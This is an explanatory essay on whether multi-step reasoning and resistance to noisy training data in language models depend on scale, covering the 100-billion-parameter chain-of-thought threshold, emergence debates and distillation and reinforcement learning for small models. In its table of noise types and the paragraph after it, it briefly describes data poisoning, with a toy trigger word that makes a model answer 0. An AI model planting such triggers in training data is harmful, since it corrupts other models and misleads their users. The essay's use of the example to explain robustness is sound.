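# Do latent reasoning and resistance to errors in language models depend on scale, and how do small models respond to noisy training data?

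## The claim about small models and the terms it depends on

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by picking one token after another from these probabilities. Models range in size from those that run on a phone to those that need a data centre. Many people who build or study them have held that only models above roughly 100 billion parameters reason, and that smaller ones have too little capacity either to ignore bad training data or to store it where it does no harm.

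The claim is hard to test as stated because "scale", "reasoning", "noise" and "robustness" each cover several things that researchers measure differently.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes. The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and scale is the number of parameters. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The largest version of Google's PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion.

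There is no agreed size limit for a "small" model. Ben Allal and colleagues call a model small if it has about 3 billion parameters or fewer and large if it has more than about 10 billion. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) uses "small" for models with up to about 30 billion. From here on, "small" means up to about 10 billion parameters.

Training tokens are the text that a model processes while it learns. SmolLM2 went through about 11 trillion of them, roughly two passes over the text its developers had collected. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that tracks AI models, gives the usual rule of thumb:

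compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For SmolLM2, the rule gives 6 × 1.7 billion × 11 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which agrees with the figure of around 10²³ that its developers report (about $250,000 worth of computing). Mixture-of-experts models activate only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters are counted.

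A model with ten times SmolLM2's parameters, trained on a tenth as many tokens, would need the same compute. If a developer instead trains both models on the same text, the larger one also gets ten times the compute, and a difference between the models could come from either the parameters or the compute. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper most closely associated with the 100-billion figure, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn that scale is often conflated with training compute.

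Errors enter each stage of training differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly web text, including any false sentences in it. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more selective set of examples, often pairs of an instruction and a good response. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination* (Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani, 2025) uses 11,265 such pairs, while a pretraining run uses trillions of tokens, so each wrong response has far more influence than a false sentence in pretraining. When a stronger model has written the responses, the procedure is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying supplied text, and it receives a reward for good ones. The reward is based on human judgements or, in subjects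 like mathematics and programming, on an automatic check. Noise at this stage means a reward for a wrong answer.

### Two meanings of "latent"

A model can reason in writing. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, it may write 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 before it answers 9. Wei and colleagues call these written steps a chain of thought. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so it does not have to get from question to answer in a single pass through the network.

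In latent reasoning, a model does the same work without writing anything before the answer. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) uses the term for multi-step inference inside the hidden state, the long list of numbers that a network passes from layer to layer. The survey estimates that a written token holds about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers can hold at most about 41,000, though a model may not use that capacity well. A common test is the two-hop question, which requires finding one fact and using it to find another. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) uses examples like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The network has to find that Adam's mentor is Drew, then that Drew has a crush on Helen, and only "Helen" appears in the output.

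Other authors use "latent" for an ability that a model already has but does not normally show. *RAST* (2025), a method for carrying the effects of reinforcement learning from a small model to a larger one, is based on the hypothesis that this training "activates latent reasoning capabilities" that the base model already had. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) explores the same idea using cues as short as the first two tokens of a response. In *MobileLLM-R1*, a paper about reasoning models with fewer than a billion parameters, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask how pretraining can give a model the "latent potential for reasoning" in the first place.

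An ability that appears only after a prompt or a little training is better called "dormant." It usually shows itself in written steps, as the model checks its work and backtracks. A small model might therefore have plenty of dormant ability and still fail every two-hop question that it must answer without writing out steps. Because dormant ability and reasoning without written steps are both called "latent," evidence for one is easily miscited as evidence for the other.

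### Five kinds of bad data

Noise is training data that is wrong, irrelevant or scrambled, whether by accident or as part of an experiment. The correct fact in each row below is 42 + 58 = 100.

| Kind of noise | Example | Is there a rule to learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 42 + 58 = 137 | No. The next sum is wrong by some other amount. |
| Coherent error | 42 + 58 = 101, and 87 + 19 = 107 | Yes: add one to every sum. |
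| Scrambled text | What is 42 + 58? "derdnuh eno si mus ehT" | Yes, if the letters always run backwards. No, if the scrambling is random. |
| Irrelevant answer | What is 42 + 58? "A triangle has three sides." | Only the habit of ignoring the question. |
| Planted example | "Zebra. 42 + 58 = 0", among correct sums without the word | Yes: answer 0 whenever "zebra" appears. |

Krestnikov (2026) distinguishes random from coherent errors in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, which trains models on the same problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. A random error can't be predicted from the question, whereas a coherent error follows from a single false rule that applies to every problem of its type. The two should therefore affect a model that learns by finding regularities very differently, even when they make up the same share of its training data.

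Scaria and colleagues scramble answers by reversing their letters or the order of their words, and they make answers irrelevant by pairing each question with the answer to another. They also use what they call counterfactual answers, which follow the form of the request but contradict its content. All of these resemble errors in real data. Faulty storage can put words out of order, carelessly merging two data sets can mismatch questions and answers, and text that one model generates to train another can be fluent but false. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, use a harsher form of scrambling. They insert random tokens between the clean ones to imitate material such as hash codes, meaningless strings of letters and digits that fill parts of the web and that no model can learn to predict.

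An example is planted if someone added it deliberately, so the last row of the table overlaps with the others. In practice attackers want a particular behaviour, and Krestnikov accordingly describes research on such poisoning as the study of coordinated, internally consistent corruption. Planted examples therefore resemble coherent errors more than random ones. A model that copes with many random mistakes may have no defence against a few hundred that are consistent with each other.

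### Four ways to resist an error

"Robust to noise" is no more precise, because a model can memorise noise and still answer other questions correctly. Du and colleagues ask how a model that has memorised the false equation 42 + 58 = 137 can still correctly answer that 87 + 19 = 106. They call this benign memorisation, and the test for it is accuracy on clean questions that were not in the training data.

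Filtering is a different achievement. Suppose the training data give 100 as the answer to 42 + 58 half the time, and 137 the other half. A model that merely reproduces frequencies will give each answer a probability of one half. A model that filters gives the correct answer more than its frequency warrants. Krestnikov measures this as a share:

share = p / (p + q)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and q is the total probability that it gives to all the wrong answers the error process could have produced. In the example, any value above 0.5 counts as filtering. The model that has perfectly memorised 137 fails this test on that question but may still pass Du and colleagues' test on all the others.

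Both of these concern the results of training. Recovery happens later, when the model is working on a problem and has already written a wrong step. Wei and colleagues give an example in which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did not recover. Asked how many 6-inch pieces come from a 4-foot wire, it wrote that 4 × 6 = 24 and answered 24. Recovery would have required a later step that converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8.

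The last sense comes from engineering. During training, developers watch the loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. The loss normally falls, but sometimes it climbs and stays up, and the run is wasted. Zhang and colleagues count a run as diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous low for at least 600 consecutive steps. A rise of 0.5 nats means that the model gives the true next token, on average, about 40% less probability than before. Stability in this sense is a weak property, because a run can be smooth even when its training data is nothing but false sums.

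### The argument in four premises

These distinctions make it possible to state the common view as an argument. This reconstruction combines remarks by different authors and adds one step that none of them supplies.

1. Multi-step reasoning appears only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more.
2. Telling a wrong training example from a right one takes such reasoning, done silently.
3. A small model has no spare parameters for storing wrong examples apart from right ones.
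4. So noise damages small models where large ones tolerate it, and noise experiments on small models say little about large ones.

The threshold in premise 1 has been widely accepted. Srivastava and colleagues describe it as the long-standing view, and Zhao and colleagues call it a "prevailing assumption", though both papers add that recent small models have challenged it. Wei and colleagues offer three observations on why small models fail. Small models fail even at easy symbol tasks, such as joining the last letters of "Amy Brown" to make "yn", when the prompt already shows the method. They are also weaker at arithmetic, a finding Wei and colleagues cite from a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. And they often never reach a usable final answer, because they repeat themselves or their reasoning doesn't arrive at one. This last failure might reflect a problem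 with output as much as with reasoning. The failures with symbols and final answers also occurred in models that were prompted to write out their steps and had not been fine-tuned for the task.

That matters for premise 2, which requires silent reasoning. A network writes nothing while it trains on a text. It computes a probability for the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters. Any judgement at that point has to happen in the hidden state. None of the authors named above asserts premise 2, but without it a threshold for reasoning would have no bearing on noise. The premise is also far from obvious. If the training text contains 42 + 58 = 100 a thousand times and 42 + 58 = 137 once, a model that only matches frequencies will almost always answer 100. Reasoning could help only where the wrong answer is at least as common as the right one.

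Developers of small models say openly that limited capacity is a reason to filter training data. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Microsoft models that includes one small enough for a phone, gives the result of a Premier League football match as an example of what to remove from a small model's training data, to leave more capacity for "reasoning". Ben Allal and colleagues write that small models tend to be more sensitive to noise, and Zhao and colleagues that noise "can easily overwhelm their limited capacity". These claims are offered as reasons for a design decision, and the evidence for them is weaker than their wording suggests. The Phi-3 example concerns trivia rather than error, since a football result is true. Ben Allal and colleagues cite the Phi-3 report and a 2017 study of noisy labels by Rolnick and colleagues, which Krestnikov cites as showing that neural networks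 tolerate massive label noise. Both uses of the study are compatible, since a small network might tolerate less noise than a large one, but neither provides a measurement of how much less in language models.

The first half of premise 4 appears as a conjecture in the introduction to Scaria and colleagues' paper. They suggest that small models, which have fewer parameters and must pack what they learn more tightly, may be "even more susceptible" to picking up spurious patterns. They use this conjecture to motivate their fine-tuning experiment, before presenting any data.

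The second half, about what we can learn from small experiments, requires an abrupt change as models grow, not just a difference between small and large ones. If damage from noise changed steadily with size, a researcher could measure it at several small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones. Wei and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning emergent because nobody could have predicted its success by extrapolating from small models alone. Premise 4 depends on the unstated assumption that resistance to noise is emergent in the same way. Zhang and colleagues warn that noise settings that are safe for small models may not be safe for larger ones, but they are worried about the large runs.

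## Where the 100-billion-parameter threshold comes from

The 100-billion figure comes from experiments that Google researchers ran in 2022. Wei and colleagues tested whether an off-the-shelf language model would solve harder problems if its prompt contained a few worked solutions. The worked solutions helped large models but made most small ones slightly worse, and the researchers put the threshold at about 100 billion parameters. The results in their tables don't divide as neatly at that size, and the threshold is much lower for newer models.

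### Eight worked examples

A prompt can include a few solved problems before the one the model has to answer. The model continues the pattern of these examples without any change to its parameters. In standard prompting, each example is a question followed by only the final answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues inserted a short solution between the two. One of their examples asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The standard version contains only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first includes the steps that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11.

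The researchers wrote eight of these examples by hand and used them for four of their five collections of maths problems. The fifth collection is multiple choice and had four examples of its own. A model's score was the percentage of final answers it got right, with no partial credit. The effect of chain of thought is the score when the examples include worked solutions minus the score when they give only the answers.

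The researchers tested three families of models in several sizes: GPT-3 (four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters), Google's LaMDA (five, from 422 million to 137 billion) and PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion). They also tested two single models, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 and OpenAI's Codex, whose size they do not give. The table shows some of the results for GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems.

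| Model | Parameters | Correct with bare answers (%) | Correct with chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

With worked solutions in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models roughly tripled their scores, while the three models below 10 billion parameters did worse than without them. The researchers read the small models' output and found fluent but illogical chains of reasoning. The losses were small. GPT-3 6.7B solved few of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems either way, dropping from about 53 correct answers to about 32.

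Two control experiments with LaMDA 137B suggest that the gains came from the content of the steps. In one, the model wrote dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. The dots gave it extra tokens to compute with but no written steps to build on, and it scored 6.4%, about the same as when it gave only the answer. In the other, the model wrote the solution after the answer and scored 6.1%.

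### Gains well below 100 billion

PaLM 62B tripled its GSM8K score with well under 100 billion parameters. The experiment also could not have located a threshold precisely, because PaLM has no model between 8 and 62 billion parameters, LaMDA has none between 8 and 68 billion, and GPT-3 has none between 6.7 and 175 billion. The change could occur anywhere in those gaps, and possibly at a different size in each family.

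On easier tests, chain of thought helped even smaller models. PaLM 8B's score rose from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 55.1% to 75.2% on a test that asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, where guessing would get about half the answers right. Chain of thought lowered PaLM 8B's score on only one of the five maths collections, GSM8K, and raised it by 1.5 to 4.3 points on the others. The paper's remark that chain of thought hurts most models under 10 billion parameters describes LaMDA and GPT-3 fairly well but PaLM poorly.

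The text and tables also differ on the symbol puzzles. Wei and colleagues write that the ability to manipulate unfamiliar symbols arises only at 100 billion parameters, but in their tables PaLM 62B joined the last letters of two-word names correctly about 85% of the time when its prompt showed the steps, compared with 6.8% when it did not.

UL2, with 20 billion parameters, is perhaps the most informative of the mid-sized models. On MAWPS, the collection that includes MultiArith, it scored 16.6% with bare answers and 19.1% with chain of thought. When the researchers used a calculator program to redo the arithmetic in the model's written steps, the score rose to 42.7%, so many of its chains had the right equations but the wrong arithmetic. On GSM8K, which has harder problems, the same correction raised the score only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so the model's errors there went beyond arithmetic.

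Models above 100 billion parameters did not always improve with chain-of-thought prompting. LaMDA 137B fell from 25.5% to 20.6% on multiple-choice algebra, and GPT-3 175B fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on a test of commonsense knowledge.

The choice of worked examples mattered too. When other people wrote the solutions, or the researchers drew them from GSM8K's own training set, LaMDA 137B scored from 12.6% to 17.6% on GSM8K. With a terser version of the original solutions, it scored 11.1%. On a puzzle about tracking coin flips, it scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. The researchers ran these checks on a model that already benefited from chain of thought, so the results don't show whether a different prompt would have let some of the smaller models benefit too.

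A second 2022 paper with the same lead author and an overlapping team, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues), lists lower figures. Chain of thought begins to help LaMDA on maths problems at 68 billion parameters, and PaLM at 62 billion on StrategyQA, a test of questions that call for several facts. The running text rounds these figures up to about 100 billion. The same list also includes LaMDA models fine-tuned to write out the intermediate results of 8-digit additions. Written steps helped these models from 40 million parameters upwards, about 1,700 times smaller than 68 billion.

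### What changed along with size

Training compute rose with parameter count across the PaLM models. Wei, Tay and colleagues give 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP for PaLM 62B and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM 540B. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, both figures correspond to between 770 and 780 billion training tokens. If PaLM 8B was trained on the same text, it used about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Comparing the models therefore cannot show whether the gains came from the extra parameters or the extra compute.

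In newer small models, a low parameter count no longer means little training compute. LaMDA's gains on maths problems began with the 68-billion-parameter version, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters, a fortieth as many, but took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP because it was trained on much more text. If the 2022 threshold was really one of compute, SmolLM2 comes close to it.

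Training data differed between model families, and the 2022 results allow a rough comparison at a fixed size. LaMDA and PaLM both have an 8-billion-parameter version. With the same worked examples, PaLM's scored 15.8% on MultiArith and LaMDA's 2.4%. On the sports questions, the scores were 75.2% and 52.1%. PaLM 62B also did twice as well on GSM8K as LaMDA 137B, which has more than twice its parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues report that PaLM 62B scored above chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, where LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B were close to guessing. They suggest that PaLM may have benefited from more computer code and more languages in its training text, or from splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, because each test would mean training another large model.

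Instruction tuning, meaning fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, complicates the GPT-3 results. Wei and colleagues probably used InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had tuned this way with human feedback, and they had to presume the models' sizes. The 175-billion-parameter model had a later version number than the three smaller ones, so OpenAI may have trained it differently. This makes the steepest rise in the table, from 2.4% to 46.9%, one of the hardest to attribute to size.

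Such thresholds can move quickly, as they did for instruction tuning. In one early study, it helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Soon afterwards, another group got similar results from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models. Wei, Tay and colleagues cite this history and warn that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, and they do not claim that any particular scale is necessary.

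### Emergence and all-or-nothing scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. They also call a technique such as chain-of-thought prompting emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until the model is large enough.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method can produce the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that restates the dispute, reports that accuracy and exact match, which give credit only when the whole answer is right, show sharp jumps, while the probability a model assigns to each correct token improves smoothly and predictably with scale.

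A simple model of a multi-step problem shows how this happens. Suppose that a solution takes k steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, that errors at different steps are independent, and that one wrong step spoils the answer. Then:

probability of a correct answer = pᵏ

A model that gets 80% of steps right solves 0.80⁸, or 17%, of eight-step problems. A larger model that gets 95% of steps right solves 0.95⁸, or 66%. An improvement of 15 percentage points per step therefore raises the final score by about 50 points. Progress is harder to see in less accurate models. A rise from 50% to 60% per step moves the final score from 0.4% to 1.7%, which would look like no change on most graphs.

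If every GSM8K problem took four steps, PaLM 8B's score of 4.1% would correspond to a step accuracy of about 45%, the 62-billion model's 29.9% to about 74%, and the 540-billion model's 56.9% to about 87%. These numbers are only rough, because real problems vary in length and real errors are not independent. But a model that scores close to zero can still do some of the steps. The formula also fits PaLM 8B's benefiting from written steps on MultiArith but not on GSM8K, if GSM8K problems take more steps.

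Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps in accuracy, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved with scale even among small models whose accuracy did not. They doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because some jumps occur on classification tasks, which have no long answer for a model to get partly right. They also could not use the loss to predict the scale at which accuracy would jump.

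Smooth measures can also mislead. Critics of emergence have used one called the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares two models whose answers don't depend on the question. On a test with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option is right a quarter of the time and averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of one quarter averages 0.75, half the first model's score, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. A gradual improvement in the Brier score could therefore come from spreading probability more evenly across the options. The paper finds that some jumps in performance still appear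 under continuous measures that avoid this problem.

Another reply accepts the formula but denies that it makes the jump an illusion. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has argued that many real tasks require every step to be right. One false step invalidates a proof, and one wrong line can stop a program from running. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, similarly criticizes counting how many tokens of an answer need correcting, because a sum with one wrong digit needs only one correction but can be off by 7,000.

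At least one kind of task also has a hard minimum, however it is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, cannot solve without a certain number of layers. But networks with the same number of parameters can have different numbers of layers, and a model that writes out intermediate steps does not have to do everything in a single pass through them. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a threshold at 100 billion parameters.

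Barak is right that final accuracy matters to users, since someone who needs correct answers to eight-step problems has little use for a model that solves 17% of them. But step accuracy is more relevant to the argument about noise. Premise 4 depends on an abrupt change with model size, and step accuracy may well change steadily even where final accuracy does not.

### A threshold at 1.6 billion

More recently, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) looked for a threshold among much smaller models. In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, they tested 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from families including GPT-2, SmolLM2, OpenELM and Gemma 2. They report that models above a critical size of about 1.6 billion parameters do markedly better on multiple-choice commonsense questions and on deduction with a chain of thought in the prompt.

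This would lower the 2022 threshold by a factor of about 60, but the line depends heavily on two models of similar size. GPT-2 XL, with 1.54 billion parameters, scored 19.57%, and StableLM 2, with 1.6 billion, scored 43.00%. A 4% difference in size is unlikely to explain that gap. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and StableLM 2 from 2024, and they were trained on different text. The OpenELM models also do not fit the threshold, and the size at which models succeed at deduction varies with the logical rule they have to apply.

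The study is stronger evidence that some models of around 2 billion parameters can follow worked reasoning in a prompt than that there is a threshold at 1.6 billion. *Analysis of Emergence of Reasoning in Language Models*, which covers models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, finds that size is one of several factors that affect success at deduction from worked examples. The others are the shape of the network (such as the width of its layers), the amount, variety and coherence of the pretraining text, and even the order of the examples in the prompt.

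### How direct is a direct answer?

All of these comparisons need a score for the model without a chain of thought, which was easy to get in 2022. Many newer models write out their reasoning even when they aren't asked to. If a "direct" score includes some of that reasoning, chain of thought looks less useful than it is.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters. Their main panel consists of 29 models of up to 35 billion parameters, all with downloadable weights and all instruction-tuned. Each model answered every question in three ways:

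- With chain of thought, the prompt told it to think step by step. There were no worked examples.
- For the requested baseline, the prompt told it to give only the final answer, without any working.
- For the forced baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the final answer into the model's reply and cut it off after at most 16 more tokens, too few for any real working.

The models often did not follow the request to give only the answer. Their answers to such requests ran past 16 tokens in 43% of cases on the two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH-500 (a set of competition problems), and in 32% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. The researchers used a language model to judge the long answers and checked its verdicts against human raters. It found at least one step of reasoning in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% of those on MATH-500. In one case, a Qwen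 model with 30 billion parameters was asked to give only the answer to a question about dividing 10 by 2/3. It first explained the rule for dividing by a fraction and got the question right, but with the forced start it got the same question wrong.

The measured gain from chain of thought can depend heavily on the baseline. On MATH-500, chain of thought raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced answers.

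The panel includes eight series, each made up of different-sized models from one developer and one generation. Ariel and colleagues used these series to test the claim that larger models gain more from chain of thought. The table gives the number of series in which the claim held.

| Test | Against the requested baseline | Against the forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
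| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

If size made no difference, larger models would gain more in about four series out of eight, which is roughly the result on GSM8K under either baseline. On MATH-500, the result depends on the baseline. BIG-Bench Hard is the only benchmark where larger models gain more in most series under both baselines. Part of that advantage may come from following formatting instructions better, because only answers in the required format were counted.

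GSM8K no longer shows a benefit of size partly because small models have caught up. With chain of thought, the median model in the panel scored 92%, compared with 56.9% for PaLM 540B in 2022. Qwen3-8B scored 25.9% when forced to answer without written steps and 94.0% with chain of thought. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on very similar problems. With scores this high, a model's gain from chain of thought mostly depends on how badly it does without written steps. Among the Mistral models that the researchers added to the panel, the one with 8.9 billion parameters gained 70 points, while the one with 675 billion gained 41 because it could already solve more than half the problems directly.

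The other half of the 2022 claim was that chain of thought hurts small models. Ariel and colleagues tested eight model series, and the smallest model lost accuracy in at most three of them, whichever test and baseline they used. There is also no sign of a jump at 100 billion parameters. The researchers ran six further models, including several with more than 100 billion parameters, and in 22 of 24 cases the gains from chain of thought fell within the range of those for the 29 smaller models.

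Wei and colleagues' 2022 baseline was probably valid, with models answering directly rather than writing out their reasoning. The bare-answer prompts included example problems with answers but no working, and Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from about 44% to 4%. The models available in 2022 were different from later ones.

### What is left of premise 1

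Premise 1 is false as a general statement about written reasoning in language models. Models with 8 billion parameters now benefit more from being told to think step by step than models twenty times their size did in 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues listed this instruction, given without worked examples, as working only for GPT-3 175B.

A narrower version of the threshold claim is still defensible. Wei and colleagues did no fine-tuning of their own, whereas every model Ariel and colleagues tested had been instruction-tuned, and developers can include written solutions in that training. The newer results therefore do not show that a prompt alone would produce step-by-step reasoning in any small base model. A model may first have to learn the individual steps well enough in pretraining, and in 2022 the usual way to achieve that may have been to train a model with more than 60 billion parameters.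 Hsiao and Dutta's results suggest that better or longer pretraining can now achieve it at around 2 billion for simple deductions. Longer problems would need higher accuracy at each step, so for any given way of training models, the size at which prompting starts to help should rise with the number of steps.

On this reading, the 100-billion figure describes particular models on particular tests and cannot mark the point below which noise becomes harmful. Premise 2 also depends on silent reasoning, which these experiments barely test. The forced answers give a first indication of how much harder silent reasoning is than written reasoning. The median model in the panel solved 92% of GSM8K's problems when it could write out its reasoning, but 26% when it had to answer immediately.

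## What small models can be trained to do with written reasoning

Wei and colleagues found their threshold by prompting models. Training is a better test of how much reasoning a small model can hold, because it changes the model's parameters. In 2026, models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored about 94% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students that has become a standard test for reasoning models. Their developers combined distillation from a stronger model with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

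### Learning from a stronger model's solutions

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes out solutions and a smaller one (the student) learns to predict them. The solutions are long chains of thought, known as traces, and they include the teacher's checks and changes of mind. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe how they did this for a 3-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company Sina Weibo:

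1. They collected problems with reliable answers or tests and generated variations on them.
2. Teacher models solved each problem several times. If a new problem had no known answer, the researchers used the one that most attempts agreed on.
3. They discarded traces with wrong answers, failing code or clearly invalid steps, along with any text that overlapped with the benchmarks.
4. They trained the student to predict the remaining traces, token by token.
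5. They trained it again on hard problems only. These had traces of at least 5,000 tokens, and an earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed at least three-quarters of its attempts at them.

Step 4 uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. For a problem x and a trace with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to each token of the trace, given the problem and all earlier tokens. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this loss from the more ambitious goal of making the student exactly as likely as the teacher to write any given solution. Summing over every possible solution is infeasible, so the student learns from the few that the teacher wrote.

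Yan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 50,000 maths solutions written by a teacher model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters. In one version, they sampled the teacher at a higher temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens come up more often. The student's loss stayed higher on these more varied solutions, but it scored 1.4 points more on AIME 2024 and 4.2 points more on AIME 2025. Doubling the number of varied solutions added nothing on AIME 2024 and 2.8 points on AIME 2025, and the researchers suspect that the student had reached the limit of what it could learn. The evidence for this limit is thin because each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

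Another weakness of distillation is that the student practises continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore added a short final training stage in which they cut off the student's solutions at random points and had the teacher finish them. Their model, DASD-4B-Thinking, was trained on 448,000 examples in all and scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025.

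### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning does not need a teacher's traces. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem and a program checks each final answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each solution then gets a score relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

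Training makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of solutions with a negative advantage less likely. If two solutions out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

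A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can improve it. Xu and colleagues removed problems that their model always or never solved, and gave the most weight to those it solved about half the time. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that reinforcement learning often reinforces solutions the base model could already produce. Distillation can supply the first successes. VibeThinker-3B went through distillation first, then reinforcement learning on maths, code and science in turn. Its developers then trained a single model on correct traces from each of these stages.

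Researchers disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better alone. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by DeepSeek in which a distilled model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, while its counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. In a similar comparison by Mistral, with a 24-billion-parameter model, the gap was under 2 points. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did better for models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and for one of 32 billion. The choice of training questions may explain some of the disagreement. A second 32-billion-parameter model in that paper did poorly after reinforcement learning, possibly because it was trained on the same questions as the 7-billion-parameter models and they were too easy for it.

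### Scores at 4 billion parameters and below

Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe the smallest model to reach 94% in their paper *Limite 1B*. They trained it from scratch on 237 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then used distillation, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table compares it with other small models and two large ones.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2026 (%) | Reported by |
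|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | 1 billion | – | – | 94.0 | Prignano and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 43.8 | 35.4 | 35.0 | Li and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | – | 36.7 | 41.0 | Xu and colleagues |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | – | 91.4 | 94.3 | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | – | 79.8 | 84.0 | Xu and colleagues |
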